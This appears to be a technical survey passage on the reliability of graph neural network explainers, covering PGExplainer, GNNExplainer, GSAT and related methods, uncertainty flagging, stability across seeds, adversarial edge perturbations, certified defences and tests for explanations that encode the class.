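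## Errors on new graphs, unstable results and tampering

Besides encoding answers, a shared explainer can make mistakes, because it is a network fitted to a limited set of graphs. Suppose PGExplainer has learned from molecules that contain only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, and a chemist gives it a molecule with a phosphate group. PGExplainer still gives every bond a weight, even though its training did not determine what these weights should be, and the resulting ranking looks like any other.

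GNNExplainer ends each search with a loss that measures how well the mask reproduces the prediction, whereas PGExplainer calculates a loss only during training. A user can still check PGExplainer's selected edges by running the target model on them, but a poor Fid− may result from the damage done by removing the other edges rather than from a bad selection.

The problem seems small on graphs that resemble the training data. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) trained several shared explainers on 80% of the graphs in each dataset. The explainers' selections preserved the target model's predictions about as well on the test graphs alone as on the whole dataset. But the test graphs came from the same datasets, so this is little evidence of how well the explainers would work on a molecule with an unfamiliar element.

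### Flagging doubtful explanations

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) proposes a way to flag doubtful outputs of a shared explainer and improve them with further computation. The paper covers Shapley values for tables and text. Computing exact Shapley values for an input with 12 features takes 2¹² = 4,096 runs of the target model, so a shared explainer learns to predict them in a single pass.

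In one of their examples, a language model classified a pizza restaurant review as negative. The compute-intensive reference explanation highlighted the words "not amazing", but the shared explainer missed them and wrongly marked "Better than". Their correction method reduced the mean squared error for this review from 0.31 to 0.07.

They offer two scores for how doubtful an explanation is:

- Deep uncertainty comes from training the same explainer several times with different random seeds. It measures how much each feature's score varies across these explainers, averaged over the features.
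- Learned uncertainty comes from a further network, which learns to predict the squared difference between the shared explainer's output and an estimate obtained by sampling.

If three explainers give a word the scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the variance is 0.11. If all three give it 0.5, the variance is 0, even if 0.5 is wrong.

The user then chooses the share of inputs that keep the fast explanation. For a share of 80%, the threshold is the lowest uncertainty that at least 80% of a separate calibration set does not exceed. Inputs above the threshold get a blend:

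final explanation = λ × shared explainer's output + (1 − λ) × sampled estimate.

Suppose a word's reference score is 0.60, the shared explainer gives 0.40 and the sampled estimate is 0.70. With λ = 0.5 the blend is 0.55, which is closer to the reference than either score. The method groups inputs by uncertainty and gives each group the λ that minimises the squared difference between the blend and a second sampled estimate, which is used because exact values would take too much computation.

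The table gives the shared explainer's mean squared error, measured from the reference explanations, before any blending.

| Dataset | All inputs | Half with the lowest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Income (UCI-Adult) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Sharing of news articles (UCI-News) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic language (Toxigen) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

Flagging reduced the error by nearly four fifths for income and toxic language, but by only about a fifth for news articles. On the two text datasets, ranking explanations by learned uncertainty identified the poor ones almost as well as ranking them by true error. On two of the four datasets, the sampled estimates were less accurate than the shared explainer, so replacing its explanations with them raised the error, but blending the two still lowered it. Blending for only 20% of inputs improved the worst explanations on all four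 datasets.

These errors measure how far the learned explainer's output is from that of an explainer that needs more computation, so a low error doesn't show that the explanation matches how the model reached its prediction. The tests also used inputs from the same datasets as the training. The network that estimates uncertainty is also learned from data, so it could fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the explainer it is meant to check.

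Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the method on graphs, so researchers would have to show separately that it works for them. One obstacle is that PGExplainer trains directly on the target model's output instead of imitating an explainer that needs more computation, so there is no reference for measuring its error. GNNExplainer's masks could serve as one, but when two groups are redundant, PGExplainer would get a large error for keeping the one that GNNExplainer happened to drop. Exact Shapley values would be a better reference because they don't depend on a random start.

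### Confidence in the explanation or in the prediction

Work on confidence scores for GNN explanations is recent. A 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Liu, Luo and Wei, cited in *NICE* (2026), covers confidence-aware explanation. *QGraphLIME* (2025) explains quantum GNNs, whose outputs vary because quantum measurement is random. It fits several simple surrogate models and measures confidence by how closely their node scores agree, which is similar to deep uncertainty.

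Other recent papers use confidence in the prediction instead. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) presents a graph model that outputs explanations and calibrated uncertainty, but the calibration applies to the predicted class. *GRAFT* (2026), which summarises feature importance over many nodes, gives more weight to nodes that the GNN classifies with high confidence. This weighting raised its fidelity score by more than 0.005 on 9 of 13 datasets, but helped little where the GNN's accuracy was below 35%.

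A GNN's confidence in a prediction is a poor guide to the quality of the explanation. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) compared explanations with planted answers on artificial graphs. Explanations tended to be less accurate for nodes that the GNN classified with a confidence of at least 0.9 than for other nodes. They found no notable difference in explanation accuracy between correctly and incorrectly classified nodes.

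### Explaining the same prediction twice

Disagreement between repeated explanations is a warning sign that can be detected without a reference. Kosan and colleagues measured it in a benchmark of 13 datasets, including molecules, proteins, film collaborations and Reddit discussions. They tested seven explainers that look for a small subgraph sufficient for the prediction. PGExplainer, Gem, TAGExplainer and RCExplainer are shared explainers, while GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and CF² work on one prediction at a time. RCExplainer trains a network to find edges whose removal changes the prediction, and its designers intended the choice of edges to withstand small changes to the graph.

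The Jaccard overlap measures agreement by dividing the number of edges in both selections by the number in at least one. Two selections of ten edges that share five have an overlap of 5/15 = 0.33. If they share eight, the overlap is 8/12 = 0.67.

In the first test, the researchers added random edges to each graph and explained the prediction again. The shared explainers consistently changed their selections less than GNNExplainer and CF² did, and RCExplainer and PGExplainer were the steadiest. GNNExplainer was also the least steady when the researchers altered node features. Kosan and colleagues attribute the difference to per-instance methods being unable to generalise to unseen data. More specifically, it may arise because a shared explainer applies the same trained function to both graphs, while GNNExplainer starts a new search for each.

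Sharing an explainer helps keep explanations steady when the data is noisy. A bank's records, for example, may contain a few wrong transfers, and an auditor would not want each one to change the explanation of a fraud flag.

The results across random seeds are more mixed. Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer three times on the same target model and kept the ten highest-scoring edges. The table gives the overlap averaged over the three pairs of runs. The last column gives the approximate overlap between two random selections of ten edges in a graph of average size. Mutagenicity is the set of 4,337 molecules that other papers call MUTAG, and Mutag in the table is a separate set of 188 molecules.

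| Dataset | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer | CF² | GNNExplainer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Proteins | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Mutag | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
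| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

GNNExplainer has the lowest overlap on five of the six datasets, but CF², which also works on one prediction at a time, has clearly higher overlap than PGExplainer on Mutagenicity and Mutag. The values for AIDS are high partly because its molecules are small. They have 16 bonds on average, so any two selections of ten bonds have many in common.

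Whether a user notices this instability also depends on the kind of explainer. GNNExplainer can give a different explanation each time it runs. A trained PGExplainer always gives the same explanation for the same graph, so its user sees no variation. Yet on Proteins, retraining it with another seed led to selections that overlapped with the original ones by only about 0.4.

GNNExplainer's selections changed from run to run but preserved the predictions about equally well. Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist and that any single one is incomplete. Two redundant groups would produce this pattern. A user who runs GNNExplainer ten times and counts how often it keeps each edge might notice both groups.

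### Explanations for different models

Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations for a GCN with explanations for three other types of GNN trained on the same data. The overlaps were generally low, and for RCExplainer on Proteins they were 0.37 to 0.42, compared with 0.88 across seeds. The researchers treat this as instability, but two GNNs may use different edges to reach the same class, in which case faithful explanations should differ.

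GNNExplainer's explanations overlapped about as little between two runs on the same GNN as between different GNN types, so comparing them across types shows almost nothing about the models. On Mutagenicity, the overlap was 0.47 between runs and 0.42 to 0.43 between types. On Proteins, both figures were 0.28. Anyone who compares two models by running GNNExplainer once on each could mistake the effect of a random seed for a difference between the models.

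The benchmark also covers explainers that look for the smallest change that would flip the prediction. For these, it measures the overlap between the changed graphs rather than the changes themselves, so the overlap can be high even when the changes differ. If two runs each delete a different bond from a molecule with 31 bonds, the resulting graphs still share 29 of the 31 bonds, an overlap of 0.94. RCExplainer's overlap of 0.96 to 0.98 on Mutagenicity is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

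### Stable but wrong

An explainer that marked all carbon–nitrogen bonds, whatever the target model used, would get a perfect overlap across seeds and models. Sharing one network across graphs can push an explainer toward marking the same pattern regardless of the model, which may be why PGExplainer did so badly on the pattern-free molecules that Proszewska and colleagues tested.

In the benchmark, PGExplainer was among the steadiest methods under noise, but its selections were consistently worse than those of other methods at preserving the prediction. GNNExplainer was usually the least steady, yet Kosan and colleagues recommend it, along with RCExplainer, for finding sufficient subgraphs. RCExplainer's selections were both steady and sufficient on many datasets.

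A change in the explanation can also be correct. An added edge may change how the GNN reaches its prediction without changing the predicted class, and a faithful explainer should then give a different explanation.

### Accuracy after the crucial edges are gone

Kosan and colleagues also tested whether a GNN needs the edges an explainer selects. They removed up to ten of the explainer's top edges from every graph, trained a new GNN on what remained and divided its accuracy by the original GNN's. The ratio stayed close to 1, so removing those edges barely changed accuracy.

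In an appendix, they interpret this result to mean that explainers "hardly capture the real cause of the GNN predictions". Their conclusion makes the milder claim that explainers capture only some of the signals the GNN learned. The milder claim is easier to defend because, as with GInX-Eval, a retrained GNN can learn to use information that the old one ignored. Ten edges are also about a third of the edges in an average Mutagenicity molecule but only a tenth of those in an average IMDB-B graph.

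A test without retraining is more informative about the original model. When Kosan and colleagues removed the selected edges and ran the original GNN again, its prediction often stayed the same, especially in datasets with large graphs. The rest of the graph was then enough for the prediction, as with the redundant groups.

### Deliberate changes to the graph

Someone with an interest in the explanation can choose which edges to change, which can distort it more than random noise would. A fraudster, for example, might want the explanation for a fraud alert to point investigators towards another account.

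Li, Geisler and colleagues tested such changes on seven artificial datasets with planted answers. They changed three to seven edges on average, in graphs with 164 to 3,374 edges. The overlap between PGExplainer's selections and the planted answers fell by 0.09 to 0.27, including a drop from 0.64 to 0.38 on one dataset. The predicted class changed for at most 0.2% of nodes. Flipping 15 edges at random lowered the overlap by 0.04 on the smallest dataset and barely changed it on the other six.

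The altered graphs also made explainers other than PGExplainer less accurate. On one dataset, the overlap with the planted answers fell from 0.71 to 0.40 for both GNNExplainer and Grad-CAM. Choosing a method without a trained explainer network therefore gives no protection. The overlap for integrated gradients was at most 0.14 even on the original graphs, so the test shows little about how vulnerable that method is.

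Part of the change in the explanations may be accurate, because the GNN may have been using somewhat different evidence. The predicted classes hardly changed, but the probabilities behind them moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, more than under random flipping.

Such tampering is also hard to detect by comparing masks. The cosine similarity between the masks before and after the changes, which is 1 for identical masks, stayed above 0.9 on all seven datasets. Random flipping often lowered the similarity more than the tampering did, while barely affecting the accuracy of the explanations.

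### A guarantee by dividing the graph and voting

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, offer protection that doesn't depend on how an attacker chooses the edges. Their method, XGNNCert, spreads the decision over many subgraphs:

1. It assigns every pair of nodes, joined or not, to one of T groups by a fixed rule that uses only the nodes' numbers.
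2. It builds T subgraphs. Each contains the graph's real edges from one group, plus every possible edge, real or not, from about 30% of the other groups.
3. The GNN classifies each subgraph, and the most common class becomes the prediction.
4. The explainer scores the edges of each subgraph that voted for this class. Each of these subgraphs votes for its highest-scoring 30% of edges, and the real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

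The extra edges in the second step don't depend on the real graph, so changing one edge alters only one subgraph. They are necessary because the real edges of a single group are too sparse to explain. Without them, only 4% to 10% of the selected edges were correct.

Altering one subgraph can switch at most one vote from the leading class to its rival, which narrows the gap by two. Changing M edges can therefore narrow the gap by at most 2M votes, so the prediction cannot change if the gap is larger than that. Suppose 45 of 70 subgraphs vote for "mutagenic" and 25 for "harmless", a gap of 20. Changing nine edges would at worst make the vote 36 to 34, and the prediction would still be "mutagenic".

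The same reasoning applies to the explanation. Suppose it has five edges and the user wants at least two of them to remain. To prevent this, an attacker has to move four rival edges ahead of the explanation's second-strongest edge. If that edge has 40 votes and the fourth-strongest rival has 27, six changes are not enough to close the gap of 13. The rivals must include edges that the attacker could add. The guarantee for prediction and explanation together is the smaller of the two numbers, here six.

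This guarantee is mathematically certain, not just highly probable, as long as the attacker doesn't delete edges of the explanation itself, which would be easy to notice.

On artificial graphs with a planted house, Li, Pang and colleagues could guarantee that XGNNCert, their method, would select at least two of five correct edges against an average of 6.2 changed edges. They also tried an actual attack that changed two edges per graph. It replaced 48% to 84% of the selected edges under V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee, and 0% to 7% under XGNNCert. They tested XGNNCert with PGExplainer and two other stable explainers, and left out GNNExplainer because its explanations vary between runs.

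### The price of the guarantee

With 70 subgraphs, the explainer has to run up to 70 times for each explanation, although the runs can be done in parallel. Storing the added edges also takes memory. A payment network with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million account pairs, so each of the 70 subgraphs would contain roughly 15 million added edges.

Accuracy also falls, more on some datasets than on others. With 70 subgraphs, the share of PGExplainer's selected edges that were correct fell from 0.740 to 0.725 on the house graphs, but from 0.531 to 0.373 on one set of molecules. The GCN's classification accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. More subgraphs generally allow a stronger guarantee, but they can make the explanations less accurate.

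XGNNCert's predictions for small molecules are hard to change partly because most of the votes don't depend on the molecule's bonds. If it divides nitrobenzene's 14 bonds among 70 groups, at least 56 groups contain no real bond. The votes of these subgraphs on the class would stay the same if the molecule lost all its bonds. The division depends on how the atoms are numbered, so renumbering them can change the result, though Li, Pang and colleagues found the effect to be small.

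The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier. The explanations of a bank's existing GNN remain as vulnerable as before, so a bank that wants the guarantee has to switch to the voting classifier. The guarantee covers whether the selected edges stay the same, not whether the model relied on them, so if PGExplainer favours the wrong bonds in most subgraphs, the vote protects those bonds too.

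## Graph models trained together with their explainer

PGExplainer and GraphMask explain a GNN that has already been trained. A self-explainable GNN instead contains a selector, which scores the edges or nodes of the input graph, and a classifier, which predicts from the graph weighted by those scores. Both are trained together on the labels. L2X and INVASE use the same structure for images and tables.

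The selection is then a step in computing the prediction, so it should be a faithful explanation. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* reported limitations in 2023, both in these models and in the measures of faithfulness. Later work has identified several specific ways the design fails.

### Random edges in GSAT

GSAT, short for Graph Stochastic Attention, is a common example. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, train it as follows:

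1. A GNN encodes the full graph and computes a vector for each node.
2. For each edge, an MLP turns the vectors of the two end nodes into a probability p.
3. GSAT keeps each edge with probability p and drops it otherwise. A smooth approximation like PGExplainer's lets gradients through.
4. The same GNN encodes the sampled graph from the beginning, and a final layer predicts the class.

The scoring works much as it does in PGExplainer, but training also adjusts the GNN. The loss is

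−log q(correct class | sampled graph) + β × sum over edges of [p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))],

where q is the model's predicted probability and r is a setting, normally 0.7. The second part is a penalty on information. For one edge at r = 0.7, it has these values:

| p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

GNNExplainer's size penalty pushes unneeded edges towards 0, while GSAT's pushes them towards 0.7. In nitrobenzene, GSAT's penalty is 0.71 when the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are at 1 and the other 12 are at 0.7. Setting those 12 to 0 would raise the penalty to 15.2. An edge at 0.7 is missing from 30% of the draws, so the classifier's prediction can't depend on it reliably. If the prediction needs the edge, the first part of the loss pushes p towards 1. The edges near 1 form the explanation.

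This penalty doesn't assume that explanations are small or connected, so it suits a molecule with two active groups far apart. The method depends on its randomness, since replacing the random draws with fixed weights worsened the results more than any other change Miao and colleagues tried.

However, random dropping does little to hide evidence that occurs several times. If any one of five edges is enough to reveal the class, and each is kept with probability 0.7, at least one remains in 99.8% of draws. The model can then predict almost perfectly without incurring a penalty, and none of the five edges stands out.

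### The case against explaining a finished GNN

Miao and colleagues argue that explaining a GNN after training gives worse results than training the GNN and its explainer together. One reason is that a GNN trained on its own has learned only from whole graphs, so its output for a subgraph can mislead the explainer. With joint training, the GNN also learns from subgraphs.

They also found that explainers can overfit. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask selected good explanations in the first 5 to 10 passes over the training data, while their loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss, but the selections matched the NO2 and NH2 groups much less well. Without a known answer to compare against, a user has no reliable way to decide when to stop training. However, an explanation that matches the expert answer less well isn't necessarily less faithful.

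The table gives the AUC against planted or expert answers, averaged over ten random seeds. The digits are MNIST images turned into graphs. IB-subgraph and DIR are also self-explainable models.

| Method | Built into the model | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | No | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| PGExplainer | No | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| GraphMask | No | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
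| IB-subgraph | Yes | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| DIR | Yes | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| GSAT | Yes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

GSAT's results also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.005 on MUTAG, compared with 0.17 for PGExplainer. It lost little or no accuracy, classifying 96.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary GIN. Joint training can't be the whole reason for GSAT's lead, since DIR is also trained jointly and its explanations on the digits were worse than chance.

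The methods in the table also explain different networks. GSAT's high AUC suggests that the GNN trained with it relies on the planted patterns, while PGExplainer's lower AUC may partly reflect a GNN that relies on something else. A bank that wants to understand the GNN it already uses can fine-tune it with GSAT, but the explanations will describe the fine-tuned model.

### What reaches the classifier

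GSAT uses its edge weights to compute its prediction, which is an advantage of joint training. However, the prediction may still depend on edges that the user isn't shown.

Node vectors are one way for information from outside the explanation to reach the classifier. The toy network's final vector for nitromethane's carbon atom, (5, 6, 2, 2), includes information from the two oxygens. If a model selected only the carbon but passed this vector to the classifier, the prediction could depend on oxygen atoms missing from the explanation. GSAT avoids this by encoding the sampled graph again. The carbon has no bonds in that graph, so it keeps its starting vector, (1, 0, 0, 0).

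But GSAT's formula weights only edges and leaves the node features unchanged. An atom that has lost all its bonds still contributes its features when the network pools the nodes. A GNN that predicts from the number of oxygen atoms would need no bonds, and the edge weights couldn't show what it was using.

Unselected edges also reach the classifier. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports that after training, these models usually stop drawing random edges and instead multiply each message by its edge's score. In the paper's experiments, GSAT's average edge weight was 0.74 on BA-2motifs and 0.44 on Mutagenicity. A user who looks only at the top few edges therefore misses much of what the classifier received. In CAL, another self-explainable model, the classifier that makes the final prediction after training receives the full graph.

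### The smallest selection with the right class

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, work out which explanations these models would give if training succeeded completely. They assume that the model always predicts correctly, that its classifier would also be right when given the full graph, and that the selector makes yes-or-no choices. Under these assumptions, they prove that the losses of GSAT and several similar models are lowest exactly when every selection R is a "trivial explanation". For a model g and a graph G, this means that

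- R is part of G,
- g(R) = g(G), and
- no smaller part of G gets the same class.

In GSAT, an unselected edge stays at r and adds no penalty, while a selected edge adds a penalty of log(1/r), or 0.36 at r = 0.7. So among selections that give the right class, the one with the fewest edges has the lowest penalty.

Models that follow different rules can have identical trivial explanations. Suppose one model checks whether a graph has an edge, and another checks whether every node has a neighbour. A triangle passes both checks, and so does any one of its edges with its two endpoints. A single edge is therefore a trivial explanation for both models, although it leaves out a node that the second model has to check.

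A stricter notion, the prime implicant explanation, distinguishes the two models. It requires the predicted class to stay the same whichever parts of the original graph are added back, and every part of the explanation must be necessary for this. One edge of the triangle is still enough for the first model, but the second needs two, because adding the third node without an edge would change its prediction. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that the two kinds of explanation coincide when the rule is that some pattern exists, such as "contains an NO2 group", and the graph satisfies it. This supports using self-explainable GNNs to search for motifs.

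Even for such rules, a trivial explanation can have zero faithfulness. The paper measures faithfulness by the harmonic mean of two scores:

- sufficiency = exp(−share of changes to the rest of the graph that alter the class)
- necessity = 1 − exp(−share of changes to the explanation that alter the class)

Suppose the rule is "has at least one edge" and the model's explanation for nitromethane is a single carbon–hydrogen bond. Changing the other five bonds never alters the class, so sufficiency is 1. But deleting the selected bond leaves five others, so the class doesn't change and necessity is 0, which makes faithfulness 0 too.

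The proof uses no trained network, so better training can't remove the problem. As with the two redundant groups, a minimal selection can be sufficient without being necessary. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues propose Dual-Channel GNNs, which combine a self-explainable GNN with a readable rule that ignores the edges. The model learns whether to use one channel or both. For example, if a task depends on the number of oxygen atoms, the rule can express this directly, and the GNN is needed only to detect patterns of bonds. On three synthetic and five real datasets, the combination predicted at least as well as ordinary self-explainable GNNs. It makes explanations more readable when a motif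 is not a suitable explanation. But "has at least one edge" is a rule about a motif, so the GNN channel would still select a single edge, with a faithfulness of zero.

### Selections that only name the class

A trivial explanation at least contains something that leads to the right class under the true rule. But when the selector and classifier adapt to each other, the selection may contain no evidence. This is the encoding problem found in L2X.

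*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes. The class is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the class. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pick the green node for class 0 and the violet node for class 1. The classifier only has to recognise the colour of the selected node. The model classifies every graph correctly, but all the reasoning happens in the selector, which remains an unexplained neural network.

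They prove that such solutions can achieve the lowest possible loss in GSAT, CAL and three other models, provided that every graph contains a suitable set of nodes and the selector makes yes-or-no choices. This seems to conflict with a theorem by Miao and colleagues. It states that if a subgraph determines the label, and the label in turn determines the subgraph, then selecting that subgraph maximises

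information about the label − β × information about the full graph.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out other selections that do equally well. If two classes are equally common, a motif that matches the class exactly carries one bit of information about the label and one about the graph, so its value is 1 − β. The choice between green and violet also carries one bit about each, so it has the same value.

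Self-explainable GNNs also learn such selections without anyone intending it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their usual losses, but chose settings that favour small selections. SMGNN penalises selection size, and DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes.

The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) is designed to find bad explanations. It adds other parts of the original graph back to the explanation in up to 50 different ways, runs the whole model on each result, and rejects the explanation if the predicted class ever changes. Suppose a model predicts class 1 if a graph has fewer red nodes than blue ones, and class 0 otherwise. For a graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, it predicts class 0 but gives the green node as the explanation. Fid− is perfect because the model still predicts 0 from the green node alone, where there are zero red and zero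 blue nodes. But adding back one blue node changes the prediction to 1, so EST rejects the explanation.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Examples of what the model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0% | 70% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | The digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
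| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 65% | Single atoms |
| Film reviews | DIR | 82.5% | 50% | Punctuation and common words |
| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4% | Emotional words |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The whole graph |

Earlier evidence on encoding came from images, tables and text. These results show that jointly trained graph models can also learn to select irrelevant nodes in ordinary training, but they don't cover PGExplainer or GraphMask. The same model can also behave very differently across datasets. SMGNN selected meaningful words in reviews but background in images, and users have no setting that reliably prevents it from selecting background.

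EST is strict by design. It rejects an explanation if even one of the 50 predictions changes, including when the change happened only because the altered graph was unlike the training data, so some of the explanations it rejected may have been sound. It also can't detect when an explanation includes irrelevant parts along with the relevant ones, which is why GSAT's selection of whole reviews passed every time. When the researchers trained models to give irrelevant explanations, EST rejected between about half and all of those explanations, while some established tests rejected almost none.

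ProtGNN and PGIB are self-explainable models that learn prototypes, or typical examples. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the prototypes that each model weighted most highly for a class. The predictions changed little, so the prototypes did not show what the models needed to recognise that class. The same paper introduces a competing model, GraphOracle. Earlier evaluations of ProtGNN and PGIB had covered only explanations of single predictions.

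### Too many edges or too few

A weaker penalty on the selection makes codes like green and violet less attractive, but it also lets the selector keep unnecessary edges. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained the same kinds of model with different random seeds and got different explanations. They trace the disagreement to redundant edges, which a weak penalty leaves in the selection.

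Developers often choose the penalty by validation accuracy, which favours weak penalties because extra edges rarely hurt the prediction. Tai and colleagues found redundancy hard to eliminate, but combining the explanations of several separately trained models reduced its effects. Using five models takes about five times as much computation as using one.

### Running the model on its own explanation

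Redundant edges also show up within a single model. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that running a model again on the edges it selected often produces a different selection. The second run can drop edges that the first one selected or add new ones, although the selection might be expected to stay the same if it contains everything the prediction needs. Most of the change affects edges outside the planted or expert answer, while the scores of edges inside it stay fairly stable.

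The immediate cause is message passing. The model scores an edge from the vectors of its end nodes, and these vectors change when the first mask weakens other edges. In the toy network, removing both nitrogen–oxygen bonds from nitromethane changes the carbon's vector from (5, 6, 2, 2) to (5, 6, 2, 0). The score of a carbon–hydrogen bond can then change even though the mask did not weaken that bond.

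*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* proposes that some edges stay stable because the model marks important edges with a signal, such as the features of their end nodes, that doesn't depend on their surroundings. The scores of other edges would depend mainly on what is around them. The paper tested this with SMGNN on BA-2motifs. At weak penalties, the scores of unimportant edges tended to change when neighbouring edges changed, and this link was weaker for important edges. With the strongest penalty, important edges also became unstable, and accuracy fell from its usual 95–97% to 81%.

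This only weakly supports the idea of a separate signal, because the nodes in BA-2motifs have no informative features. Motif edges may stay stable there because their neighbours also belong to the motif. If the first mask keeps the whole motif, the surroundings of its edges hardly change.

Both papers use the instability to improve explanations. Tai and colleagues train the model normally, freeze its GNN encoder, and then fine-tune the selector and classifier with an extra loss, the absolute difference between the first mask and the second. In one example, the explanations from five separately trained models became more alike and closer to the human annotation.

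Self-Denoising, the correction in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises*, needs no further training. It runs the model a second time and lowers the score of each edge that changed:

new score = max(0, (1 − η × |first score − second score|) × first score),

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.30 gets a new score of 0.40. One that goes from 0.70 to 0.68 gets 0.69 and moves ahead of it.

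The paper tested the correction on four types of model and four datasets. The AUC against the planted or expert answers rose in all 16 combinations, and the correction added 4% to 6% more computation. Most gains were small. The largest was from 0.835 to 0.874, for a graph attention network detecting benzene rings, while GSAT went from 0.990 to 0.991 on Mutagenicity.

The correction's effect on faithfulness is less clear. On Mutagenicity, when the attention network was given only its explanation as input, the predicted class changed for 0.4% of molecules before the correction and 1.2% after it. The paper attributes this rise both to unfamiliar inputs and to the measure, which gives better scores to larger explanations. This network's average edge weight was 0.89 before the correction, so its original explanation had removed very little.

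A stable selection can still be a code for the predicted class. In the colour-counting example, a selector given only the green node selects it again, and the classifier again predicts class 0. The explanation is perfectly consistent but shows nothing about red or blue. Tai and colleagues also argue that self-consistency follows if the model makes the same prediction from the explanation as from the full graph, but a model could keep two redundant groups in the first run and only one in the second without changing its prediction.
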